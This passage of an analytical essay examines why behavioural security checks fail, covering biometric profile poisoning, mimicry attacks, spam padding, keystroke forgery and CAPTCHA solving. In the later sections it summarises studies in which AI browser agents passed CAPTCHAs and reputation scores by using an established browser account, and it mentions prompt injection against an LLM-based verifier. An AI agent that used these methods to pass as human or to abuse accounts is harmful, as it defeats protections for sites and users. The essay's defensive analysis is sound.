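where the two values on the right are the shares of attacks that each route lets through. Take the service with 1,000 attacks per million sessions and a check that misses 2% of them. Suppose 1% of legitimate users fail the check and go to a fallback that would let through 30% of impostors. Once attackers head straight for the fallback, 300 get in instead of 20. The route built for 1% of users now sets the security of every account.

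In 2012, for example, intruders used account recovery to take over the Apple account of Mat Honan, a journalist at WIRED. The caller could not answer the account's security questions, but Apple's phone support staff issued a temporary password after the caller gave a billing address and the last four digits of a credit card. The intruders had obtained those digits through Amazon's support line. No machine learning was involved, and a better login detector would not have helped, because the recovery process bypassed it.

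An exemption for AI agents would be even easier to abuse. Choudhary and colleagues' detector recognises the automation tool, so an attacker could probably get the "agent" label by using Playwright, without having to imitate a person. An operator therefore needs evidence of who is behind the agent. Cloudflare, which protects websites, lets agents identify themselves with cryptographic signatures. The scheme only covers agents that choose to take part, and *FP-Agent* concludes that self-identification alone is not a reliable way to control this traffic.

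### Profiles that update themselves

Another remedy is to update the stored profile as the user changes. Apple's Face ID can add a new sample to the profile after a successful unlock. According to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019), it also does so when the correct passcode promptly follows a rejected scan. This helps an owner who has grown a beard, but it also lets the passcode fallback change which faces the main check accepts.

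An impostor can exploit such updates by presenting a series of faces that starts close to the victim's, each slightly more like the impostor's own. Every accepted sample shifts the profile, which makes the next one acceptable. In a simplified version, faces lie on a line with the victim at 0 and the impostor at 3, and the system accepts anything within 1 of a stored sample. Samples at 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7 are enough, because the impostor's own face is then within 0.3 of a stored one. A system that compares new faces with the average of all stored samples takes more samples to fool. If it starts with five samples at 0, the impostor needs 36 more, each at the edge of what the system accepts, to bring the average to 2, within 1 of the impostor's face.

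Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on face-recognition systems, assuming an attacker who has a photograph of the victim and physical access to the camera. When the attacker knew which neural network the system used, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to insert a sample. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in about 15%. The system still recognized the victim, who therefore had little reason to suspect anything. These are laboratory results and do not show how common such attacks are.

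One defence checks the direction of successive profile updates, because an impostor's samples all pull the profile the same way. It detected over 99% of attacks after two inserted samples. But some legitimate changes also have a consistent direction, and the equal error rate for telling the two apart was between 7% and 14%. At that setting, the defence would wrongly flag about that share of genuine updates.

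### What it costs to adapt

Requiring a password or PIN before each update prevents anyone who does not know it from carrying out the step-by-step attack. Microsoft's Windows Hello does this, but entering the password or PIN interrupts the user, as does regular re-enrolment. For keystroke profiles, Parkinson and colleagues recommend re-enrolment over choosing a method that loses accuracy more slowly, because the most accurate of their four methods at the start was still the most accurate seven weeks later.

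Defenders can also judge each person against that person's own history instead of a general norm. Feedzai, another company that sells fraud detection, credited this approach for its models continuing to work in 2020. The claim is plausible, since a customer who has always bought groceries online looks normal in a lockdown, but it comes from the vendor. New customers have no history to compare against, and an existing customer's history goes out of date when their life changes.

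Retraining on recent data addresses a shift across the whole population. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that genuine users, unlike fraudsters, change their behaviour largely independently of what the detector blocks. Retraining still requires recent payments correctly labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and these are hard to collect quickly during a sudden change.

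A more recent approach replaces the fixed threshold with a judgement that takes context into account. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) identified 50 people by the sound of their blowing on a phone, and used a language model to judge each attempt against the user's earlier ones. Accuracy was 99.46%, compared with 99.09% for a fixed threshold, so errors fell from about nine to five per 1,000 attempts. This is a small improvement, measured on few people. The language model also exposes the system to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the model's input, and the paper lists this among the threats the system has to withstand.

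## Attackers who imitate legitimate behaviour

Exclusivity fails when attackers start to show the feature, often just by copying someone or something that already has it. An attack altered in this way is called mimicry.

### An attack padded to look normal

The term "mimicry attack" comes from intrusion detection. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, worked out such an attack on pH, a detector that monitors a program's system calls. These are its requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or send data. During training, pH records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes. Afterwards, it slows the program down and alerts the administrator when it finds runs missing from that record. The invariant assumption is that a program produces unfamiliar runs when, and only when, it has been hijacked.

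Suppose a detector records runs of two system calls, and normal operation contains only the pairs ab, bc, cd and da. An attack that needs call a followed directly by call d produces the unfamiliar pair ad and sets off an alarm. If the attacker makes the calls a, b, c, d instead, every pair is familiar. The attack still works as long as b and c don't interfere with it, and Wagner and Soto found that attackers can make almost any system call harmless to the attack. Adding calls does not help if the attack needs a call e that never occurs in normal operation, because every pair containing e is unfamiliar.

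In general, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's aim. Undetected mimicry is possible exactly when

$$\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{M} \neq \emptyset.$$

For a detector like pH, a computer can check this condition in less than a second.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and confirmed that it detected a ready-made attack on the server. Their first search for a disguised version found nothing, because the attack used three system calls that the server never made during training. They therefore changed the attack so that it only added a hidden administrator account, instead of giving the intruder an interactive command prompt. A second search then found a sequence of about 135 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence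 contained no unfamiliar run of calls, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it.

Wagner and Soto demonstrated this on one program with one attack. They checked the sequence against the detector's record but never ran it as a working exploit. They also assumed, without testing it, that the attacker knows roughly what that record contains. This is plausible because the same software behaves similarly on similar machines.

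Designers responded by recording more about each call, such as the point in the program it came from. In 2005, *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* described a way around these additions, so attackers again had only to find a sequence of calls that the detector would accept.

Wagner and Soto's ready-made attack also included steps for escaping a common confinement measure, whether or not the target used it. They concluded that once a weak protection becomes widespread, attackers routinely build the countermeasure into all their attacks. Even an attacker who has never heard of the protection will then get past it.

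### Good words in spam

Spam filters that score words, such as SpamBayes, have a similar weakness. Words typical of legitimate mail lower a message's score, so a spammer can lower the score by adding them, without removing the advertisement.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it takes to get spam past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight separately from its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail, and the other was maximum entropy, which adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

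| What the spammer does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares word frequencies in public texts, with no access to the filter | 112 words | 149 words |
| Sends about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Sends about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could test it. Its weights included more extreme values, so a few well-chosen words were enough to get spam past it. Comparing the two filters on past spam would have favoured the more vulnerable one.

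Adding words picked at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, not less. Lowd and Meek attribute this to spammers having already padded their messages with random words, which the filters had learned to associate with spam. Crude imitation can therefore become evidence of an attack if enough attackers use it.

Retraining uses this effect. When spammers padded their messages with words from lists obtained through test messages, the amount of spam blocked fell by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on a sample that included padded spam. On new messages with the same padding, both filters blocked as much spam as before the attack, to within 0.2%, or slightly more. The test covered only one round against a known word list, and the defence depends on retraining faster than spammers can find new words.

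Reducing a detector's reliance on features that attackers imitate also requires having other features to fall back on. A spam filter with 290,000 features can lower the weight of a few hundred overused words and still work, but a blink detector that learned to ignore blinking would have no features left to use.

Whether the test messages are worth sending depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

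### Typing rhythm

Typing rhythm is harder to copy than vocabulary because it consists of hundreds of small delays that people do not consciously control. Early tests of typing-based authentication made it look even harder because they commonly used "zero-effort impostors", who type in their own way without trying to imitate the victim. Such tests estimate how often attackers who are unaware of the check would match the victim's rhythm. Later studies found that even simple forgeries could substantially increase the share of impostors accepted.

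Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) tested a range of forgeries in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, a study of malicious USB devices that computers accept as keyboards and that type commands by themselves. Their detector tries to tell any human from any machine using only how long each key is held down and the gap before the next one. This avoids enrolling users but makes the attacker's task easier, because any human-looking rhythm will do.

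They took 18,816 recorded typing sessions and replaced the human timings with synthetic ones, keeping the text the same. The forgeries came from three levels of attacker:

- A naive attacker draws delays at random from the human range, or preserves only a slight connection between neighbouring delays.
- A context-aware attacker makes each delay depend on the keys before it, using statistics from the same person's typing.
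- An attacker whom the study calls adaptive trains neural networks on human typing and lets them generate the timings.

Detectors easily recognised forgeries from the generator they were trained on. Given 70 keystrokes, one type of model reached an AUC above 0.9 for every generator. Detectors were much less consistent on unfamiliar generators. Those trained on one kind of random delay recognised other random delays, but not ones in which neighbouring delays were slightly related. Some detectors trained on context-aware forgeries also recognised the neural networks' output, with an AUC above 0.9, but detectors trained on that output did not reliably recognise the simpler forgeries.

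Training on a mixture of four generators gave broader coverage but left a gap where nobody would look for it first.

| Forged timing | AUC of the mixture-trained detector |
|---|---|
| Independent random delays | above 0.9 |
| Random delays with a slight connection between neighbours | 0.71 |
| Delays that depend on preceding keys | above 0.9, except one generator at 0.89 |
| Delays from neural networks | above 0.9 |

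The forgeries that evaded this detector best came from the level that the study treats as an intentionally weak baseline. Lotto and colleagues conclude that evasion depends more on differing structurally from what the detector has seen than on sophistication. One possible reason is that the neural networks reproduced only a narrow range of human typing, which a detector could learn to recognise.

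The conclusion applies to a limited kind of attacker. Even the attacker labelled adaptive does not know the detector's parameters, and the researchers trained the neural networks to resemble people rather than to get past the detector. No attacker in the study adjusted forgeries in response to the detector's decisions, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers did with their test messages. An attacker who did so might quickly find the gap in the table. The researchers also never played the forgeries through a real device, which might add its own delays.

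Even with the good figures, false alarms remain a practical problem. Someone who types 10,000 characters a day fills about 143 windows of 70 keystrokes. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, that person would cause more than one false alarm a day. The study reports AUC but no false alarm rate, so it does not show whether the detector could do better than 1%.

### Puzzles that machines were not supposed to solve

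A CAPTCHA is useful only as long as programs cannot solve it. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA* (2003), borrowed their reasoning from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is secure as long as some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Under their definition, at least a share $\alpha$ of people must pass the test with probability greater than $\beta$, and anyone who writes a program that passes with probability greater than $\eta$ must thereby be able to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

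The first part is universality and the second is a version of exclusivity. It is more careful than the blink test's version because the definition assumes an attacker who knows everything about how the test works except the random choices made for each puzzle. The test's security therefore cannot depend on secret databases or secret code. Von Ahn and colleagues called the result a win-win situation, in which either the test tells people from programs or somebody has solved a useful problem.

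CAPTCHA's inventors acknowledged that nobody can prove a program cannot pass a test that people pass, because from a mechanistic point of view the human brain is itself a program that passes it. They also noted that many researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. "Hard" in their definition only means that no current program can solve the problem. The assumption could therefore be expected to fail at some unknown date, though a new program could not undo the checks a site had already made.

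As long as people pass a test more often than programs do, a site can make up for a small gap between them by repeating the test. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. The number of repetitions needed is roughly proportional to $1/(\beta-\eta)^2$, where $\beta$ is the pass rate for people and $\eta$ the pass rate for programs. If people pass 95% of tests and programs 15%, the gap is 0.80. If programs improve to 90%, the gap is 0.05, which is 16 times smaller, and the site needs about 256 times as many repetitions. Once programs do better than people, repeating the test increases the programs' advantage.

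Programs got better at solving CAPTCHAs. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) recounts that generative models broke the distorted-text puzzles and deep learning then broke the picture-selection puzzles. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists success rates of 71% and 83% on the picture puzzles of Google's reCAPTCHA v2, and reports that a later solver was almost perfect on the types of object it had been trained on.

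These solvers were built for particular puzzles, so a site could defeat them by switching to a different one. Halligan, the solver presented in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025), removed much of that advantage. It uses a general-purpose model that interprets both images and text, and needs no training on a particular puzzle. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. Over 30 days, it also solved 70.6% of the previously unseen challenges it received from services that normally pass them to human workers. More than a quarter of its failures in the first test were nearly correct, such as a slider a few pixels out of place, according to the paper's project page. Salman and Bicakci put its cost at $2.40 per 100 solutions.

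Altering the images did not restore the gap for long either. Salman and Bicakci combined a fast specialist model with a slower general one and identified 85.4% of test images correctly. Specially crafted distortions cut the specialist's accuracy from 83% to 0%, but the general model still scored 75%. Training the specialist on the general model's answers brought its accuracy back to 65%. In a simulated year of monthly changes to the site's distortions, the solver recovered each time.

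Some puzzles remained difficult for longer. *COGNITION* (2025) tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA and found that they could solve those based on recognising something but struggled to count dice or click items in a given order. In Song, Su and colleagues' *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of ten puzzle types, the best of eight agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% overall, including every text puzzle, but only 56% of those that required clicking icons in order. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests, so these gaps may be smaller now.

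Making CAPTCHAs harder may block some bots again, but only by also shutting out some people. *Bots Are Better than Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a study in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The study describes the puzzles as increasingly difficult for both bots and humans.

### The right answer by a different route

Many sites stopped relying on CAPTCHA answers. Xu and colleagues describe how reCAPTCHA v3 and a competing product from Cloudflare dropped the puzzles and score the visitor's behaviour instead. An agent may fail to reproduce human behaviour even when it makes no mistakes.

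In a 2026 study, Song and colleagues repeated eight of their puzzle types, this time requiring the recorded clicks and drags to be consistent with actually solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45.0%.

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared 97 people with 150 runs by three AI agents on 30 short tasks, including CAPTCHAs and classic psychology experiments. On the CAPTCHAs, people and agents scored about equally but differed in the order in which they clicked the tiles and how often they changed row or column. Across the 13 tasks on which people's and agents' scores matched, a classifier that used only the scores reached an AUC of 0.55, little better than guessing. A classifier that used features of the solving process,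 such as whether a player sticks with a choice after winning, reached 0.88.

Nobody had trained these agents to behave like people, so up to this point the study resembles a test with zero-effort impostors. Rmus and colleagues then trained language models on human behaviour in three of the tasks and measured how often a classifier classified each model's sessions as human.

| Model | Sessions taken for human |
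|---|---|
| Agents as sold | 20% or less |
| Centaur, a model trained on 10.7 million human decisions | 44% |
| Models trained to copy people's choices in the task | 42% |
| Models trained to match the measured process features | 66% |
| The same models, judged on features left out of their training | 39% |
| The same models, judged on a different task | 20% |

The best model trained on process features passed 90.5% of the time. As more agents pass, a pass becomes weaker evidence that a visitor is human. Suppose the classifier accepts 95% of real people. If 20% of agents also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the visitor is human by 0.95/0.20, or nearly 5, but if 66% pass, it multiplies them by only 1.4.

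The last two rows are more encouraging for defenders because the models had learned specific features and did not become human-like in general. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually so that attackers have no fixed target. That may work for a while, but it relies on attackers not knowing what comes next, and von Ahn and colleagues' definition allows only the random details of each puzzle to be secret. A site that invents a new kind of task must also learn how people behave on it before it can judge whether a user is human, and attackers can collect the same data.

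The trained models only took part in text versions of three tasks, so the experiment does not show whether they could also reproduce human clicks and timing in a browser. Three of the four authors work for the company Proof of Human, which presumably benefits if process checks look promising. *CogArena* (2026), a newer benchmark that has agents take part in online psychology experiments, cites early evidence that agents can reproduce the shape of human response-time distributions. Timing is one of the process features that defenders would most like to keep exclusive to humans.

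### Can a machine learn to produce whatever a system can observe?

These cases suggest a general argument against behavioural checks, namely that whatever a system can observe, a machine can learn to produce. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. A system judges users only by what it records, such as system calls, key timings or clicks.
2. Attackers can get examples of legitimate recordings, or can learn from the system's decisions.
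3. With enough of either, a program can produce recordings that the system accepts.
4. Producing them does not ruin the attack.
5. Doing so costs less than the attack is worth.

If all five hold, the feature is not exclusive to legitimate users, however human it seems. The first is true of any automated check. The others hold only in some settings.

The second premise is strongest when the system checks only whether the user is human, because anyone's behaviour can serve as an example. Lotto and colleagues' forgers could learn from public typing data. The premise is weaker when the system checks whether the user is Anna, because the attacker then needs data on Anna. Lotto and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgers with samples of the victim's own typing were a greater threat than those without. In the Telenor login data, attackers who knew more about the victim were also harder to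 stop. The premise fails completely for a well-kept password, because other people's passwords do not reveal it.

The third premise does not require perfect imitation. Let $P$ be the distribution of recordings from legitimate users and $Q$ the distribution from imitators. Any detector amounts to a set $R$ of recordings that it flags, so $Q(R)$ is the share of attacks caught and $P(R)$ is the false alarm rate. It follows that

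$$Q(R) - P(R) \;\le\; \max_{S}\,\bigl(Q(S) - P(S)\bigr) = d,$$

where $S$ ranges over all possible sets of recordings and $d$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. If $d$ is 0.05 and the detector may flag only 0.1% of legitimate sessions, it can catch at most 5.1% of the attacks, however clever it is.

The same inequality shows why good but imperfect imitation can still fail. The value of $d$ usually grows as the system sees more of the same user, so an imitator who gets through one login may be detectable after a hundred if the small errors are consistently in the same direction. In the Padua study, longer samples helped up to about 70 to 100 keystrokes but added little beyond that. A real detector will also fall short of the limit, because it checks only the features its designers chose.

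Most of the evidence in this section supports the fourth premise. Spam with extra words still advertises the product, and solving a CAPTCHA correctly does not limit what the attacker can do afterwards. Wagner and Soto's intruder lost the interactive command prompt but still gained lasting access to the machine. A file server that made even fewer kinds of call in normal operation would have left the intruder fewer ways to do harm, so Wagner and Soto advised keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible.

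Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the scale of the attack. A spammer can use one word list for millions of messages, while a forger who needs recordings of a person's typing must collect new ones for each victim. A behavioural check can therefore protect ordinary accounts as long as imitation costs more than an account is worth, even if a determined attacker could pass it. Where training a model to imitate people is too expensive, attackers may not need one. They can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs or buy accounts that systems already trust, and a deepfake can retain the pulse signal from its source video, so the forger doesn't have to model one.

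## Attackers who buy, borrow or steal legitimate signals

Attackers who hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, buy old accounts or route traffic through home internet connections do not need to fake the signals of legitimate users. Those signals stay exclusive to legitimate users only if they cost more than attackers are willing to pay.

CAPTCHAs have worked this way in practice, although their inventors based them on the difficulty of AI problems. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes an economic premise, in which a task that is easy for a person but expensive to automate imposes that expense on anyone who registers accounts or copies pages at machine speed.

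The forging cost is what an attacker spends per attempt to show the feature, whether by imitation, purchase or theft. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a success earns $v$, the attack pays when the forging cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < p\,v.$$

### Classification as a game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, applied this reasoning to a game between a spam filter and a spammer. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, and every delivered message brings a fixed gain. The spammer's best treatment of a message $x$ is

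$$A(x)=\begin{cases} x^* & \text{if the filter blocks } x \text{ and } W(x,x^*)<\Delta U,\\ x & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $x^*$ is the cheapest altered version that the filter would accept, $W$ is the cost of the alterations and $\Delta U$ is the gain from delivery. The cost can include lost sales, since editing an advertisement until it no longer advertises gains the spammer nothing.

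Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer lost one unit for each word it added and gained 20 for each delivered message, so it could add up to 20 words without a net loss. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the spammer responded and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the response. For each incoming message, it estimates which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. That filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

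This works if the designer knows the spammer's costs and the spammer makes the best move. The formula gives a blatant spam message zero probability of being spam if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because the model assumes nobody would send it undisguised. A spammer who doesn't bother to disguise such messages could therefore get past the filter.

The game also did not settle when both sides kept responding. Words the spammer added came to look suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, then used them again once they looked innocent. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and instead studied how attackers could learn enough about it to attack it.

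Honest people also change their behavior in response to classifiers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books without reading them. In the paper's model, the decision maker publishes a rule, and applicants then change their features whenever doing so would get them accepted at a cost below the value of acceptance.

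Suppose a school place is worth $500 to a family and a book costs $10, so a family will buy up to 49 books to get in. The school wants children from homes with more than 100 books. If it requires 100 books, every family with at least 51 can profitably qualify. If it requires 150, only families that already had more than 100 will qualify, as the school wanted. Hardt and colleagues proved that a threshold of this kind is close to the best possible rule when the cost of a change is the difference in price between the two states. For arbitrary costs, they showed that even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

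The higher bar burdens honest applicants, because a family with 120 books must now buy 30 more. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites earlier work showing that classifiers hardened against gaming generally force some qualified people to spend money or effort to be accepted, and that the outcome is unfair when some people can game more easily than others. An online shop faces the same problem if it starts requiring older accounts because criminals have learned to buy young ones.

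Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses money by removing a web address or phone number but can add words almost for free, and simulated how spammers would respond. Their classifier beat a standard one once the simulated spammers gamed the classifiers even slightly, including when the assumed costs were substantially wrong. A designer may therefore need only a rough idea of which features are expensive to change.

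### Faking a feature and really changing

Some changes that people make to satisfy a classifier are real improvements. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming as a response that changes the classifier's prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement as one that changes both. Their example is a software company that prefers applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, applicants who pad their records are gaming the rule.

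Past data may look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as identifying which features cause the quality the decision maker wants. Knowing the causes is still not enough, because a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving costs less than every way of gaming, according to an earlier result cited in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026).

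Using reputation signals in security mostly encourages people to game them. For example, old accounts tend to belong to honest people, but a criminal who buys one is no more honest than before. One exception is a customer who adds a second login step to get a higher transfer limit from the bank, because the extra step makes that customer harder to impersonate.

### What a trusted browser is worth

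Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, measured what it takes to get automated software past four widely used defences. They built seven login pages and protected them with hCaptcha, Google's reCaptcha v2 and v3, and Cloudflare's Turnstile. hCaptcha and reCaptcha v2 can pose picture puzzles, while Turnstile runs code on the page instead, as a Cloudflare product director explained to IT Brew (2025). reCaptcha v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, and sites accept scores above 0.5 by default.

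Ousat and colleagues first tried seven commercial solver services. A customer sends the service the details of a check, and human workers, software or both return a token, a string that shows the website that the visitor has passed. The services charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions. The researchers made 100 attempts for each page a service supported and had the defence's own vendor verify every token.

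| Defence | Services that support it | Tokens accepted | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% for one, 100% for the other | 93 seconds |
| reCaptcha v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49 to 53 seconds |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14 to 17 seconds |
| reCaptcha v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, 23% on average | 18 seconds |

Ousat and colleagues summarise this as a 100% success rate against challenge-based defences, which is true except for one service on hCaptcha's hard puzzles. The services also beat Turnstile every time, although it poses no puzzle, so removing the puzzle is not enough to stop them. The researchers think reCaptcha v3 did better because its score depends on browsing history, and a token produced on a solver's own computers carries little of it.

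Solving services can still be cheap when their success rate is low. The best service against reCaptcha v3 succeeds 63% of the time and charges at most $3 per 1,000 solutions, so an accepted token costs less than half a cent even if the service charges for failures. The score stops cheap outsourcing only if the site also penalizes failed attempts, for instance by blocking the account after a few of them.

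Next, the researchers had six off-the-shelf AI agents that operate a browser try to log in 20 times at each defence. One, Perplexity's Comet, refused to fill in the login forms on safety grounds. Such refusals may be uncommon. hCaptcha reported in October 2025 that the agent products it had tested on 20 kinds of abuse attempted nearly every malicious request, though the company sells protection against such agents.

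Agents with a built-in puzzle solver got past hCaptcha and reCaptcha v2. Only one agent, an extension running in an ordinary copy of Chrome signed in to a consumer account, consistently got past reCaptcha v3. To find out why, Ousat and colleagues changed only the browser in four agents that allowed it. The table shows how many of the four agents got past each defence, with 20 attempts per combination.

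| Browser the agent used | reCaptcha v2, invisible | reCaptcha v3 | Turnstile, invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's default browser | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Genuine Chrome in a private window | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Genuine Chrome with a new Google account | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Genuine Chrome with an established account and its history | 2 | 4 | 3 |

reCaptcha v3 gave every visit a score of 0.1 until the researchers supplied the established account. Successful visits then scored between 0.7 and 1.0. A new account made no difference. Turnstile depended mostly on whether the browser was genuine and on how the agent produced its clicks and keystrokes. The two defences therefore rely on different invariant assumptions, and neither assumption concerns whether a person is present.

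The established account was enough to pass reCaptcha v3 but only sometimes enough to pass invisible reCaptcha v2. In the paper's results, two agents still failed v2 with the account, although the paper states at one point that every agent passes.

The same account worked for different agents and different pages. With that account, the choice of language model affected only whether the agent completed the login form. Two agents running four language models finished 710 of 800 logins, and reCaptcha v3 scored every one of them at 0.9 or above. Ousat and colleagues point out that a site cannot respond by raising its threshold, because genuine users score in the same range.

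Many sites depend on this score. The researchers examined 350,174 popular landing pages and found at least one of the four defences on 35,786. reCaptcha v3 accounted for 67% of these.

### How far the result reaches

*Broken Gates* does not show which part of the established profile made Google trust it, because the researchers did not separately test its cookies, browsing history and records of use of Google's services. They also used only desktop Chrome, and the scoring is secret and can change at any time. They made only 20 attempts per combination, so a defence that blocked all 20 could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 14%.

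Ousat and colleagues already owned the account, so they report no price for one. They made roughly a thousand attempts with the established profile, all on their own pages and none of them abusive, so the study does not show how long an account would keep its score if an attacker used it to try thousands of stolen passwords on other people's websites.

Their broader claim is that a defence without friction must trust signals that ordinary people can easily supply, and that this guarantees attackers can acquire the same signals. The first half is convincing, but "guarantees" goes too far. Almost anyone can get a passport, but getting a thousand is hard. A signal can be easy for each legitimate user to supply but hard for an attacker to acquire in bulk, if attackers need many and cannot share or reuse one. The study's own recommendations are consistent with this, since they include tying trust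 to a device or account that an attacker cannot transfer and treating a solved puzzle as weak evidence.

### Why reuse decides

An invented example shows how much reuse matters. An attacker has a list of passwords leaked from other websites and tries them at an online shop, which uses both a puzzle and a reputation score. An attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time and a success earns $5, so an attempt is worth 2.5 cents. A solver charges 0.2 cents for the puzzle. An established account costs $20, and the attacker can use it for $n$ attempts before it loses its good score. In cents, the forging cost per attempt is

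$$c(n) = \frac{2000}{n} + 0.2.$$

| Attempts per account | Forging cost per attempt | Profit or loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.2 cents | 17.7 cents loss |
| 500 | 4.2 cents | 1.7 cents loss |
| 870 | 2.5 cents | about zero |
| 2,000 | 1.2 cents | 1.3 cents profit |
| 10,000 | 0.4 cents | 2.1 cents profit |

At 2,000 attempts per account, the attack is still profitable if the solver's price doubles or if the account costs $40 instead of $20. Limiting each account to 100 attempts makes the attack lose a lot of money. Raising the account price 20-fold would have the same effect as cutting reuse 20-fold, but a defender has much more control over reuse than over what criminals charge each other.

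The example leaves out the cost of running the agent, which can exceed the solver's fee. One of the faster combinations in *Broken Gates* used about 32,000 tokens of language-model text per login. At an assumed 20 cents per million tokens, that adds 0.6 cents to each attempt. At 2,000 uses, the attack would still make money, but only about half as much.

A limit on uses per account also protects only targets of modest value. If a success earned $50, an attempt would be worth 25 cents, and the attack would be profitable even at 100 uses per account. Each shop also sees only the attempts made on its own pages, so an attacker could use one account 100 times at each of 20 shops. The company that issues the reputation score can see activity across sites, but it cannot simply limit visits, because an ordinary person may load 100 protected pages in a week. It could limit something that ordinary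 people rarely do, such as logging in to dozens of different customers' accounts from one browser.

Attackers already combine several of these signals. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 criminal groups by Kasada, a company that sells bot protection, in which 65% of attacks used solver services and residential proxies. These proxies route traffic through home internet connections, so it seems to come from an ordinary household. The attacker borrows the household's good reputation, and the household may face extra checks if that reputation suffers.

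A defender can also charge for every attempt, so that the attacker cannot spread the cost of an account over many attempts. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposes making web agents pay an adjustable cost for access to a resource. In the example, a charge of 1.5 cents per attempt would stop the attack even if the attacker used each account 2,000 times. Legitimate customers' agents would also have to pay, though a shopper who logs in once a week would hardly notice.

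### What the vendors answer

hCaptcha and Google published their positions before *Broken Gates* appeared, so neither company addresses its measurements directly. hCaptcha (2026) argues that puzzles remain effective because they raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down, which reduces the total volume. Some of the measurements support this. Only two of the seven solver services handled hCaptcha at all, the hard puzzles took about a minute and a half, and no agent solved the most difficult ones. But the two services charge at most 0.3 cents per solution, which adds only 0.1 cents to the attack in the example. An attacker can also order many solutions at once, so the delay matters mainly when solvers are in short supply.

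Google has moved towards checking devices. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, announced a platform that also deals with AI agents and, in suspicious cases, can ask a visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua reports in *QR-код вместо "Я не робот"* that Google deliberately made this step hard to automate, to make fraud unprofitable. Google also claims that its fraud model reduces successful account takeovers by 51% on average. That figure covers the whole model, so it does not show what the QR code contributes.

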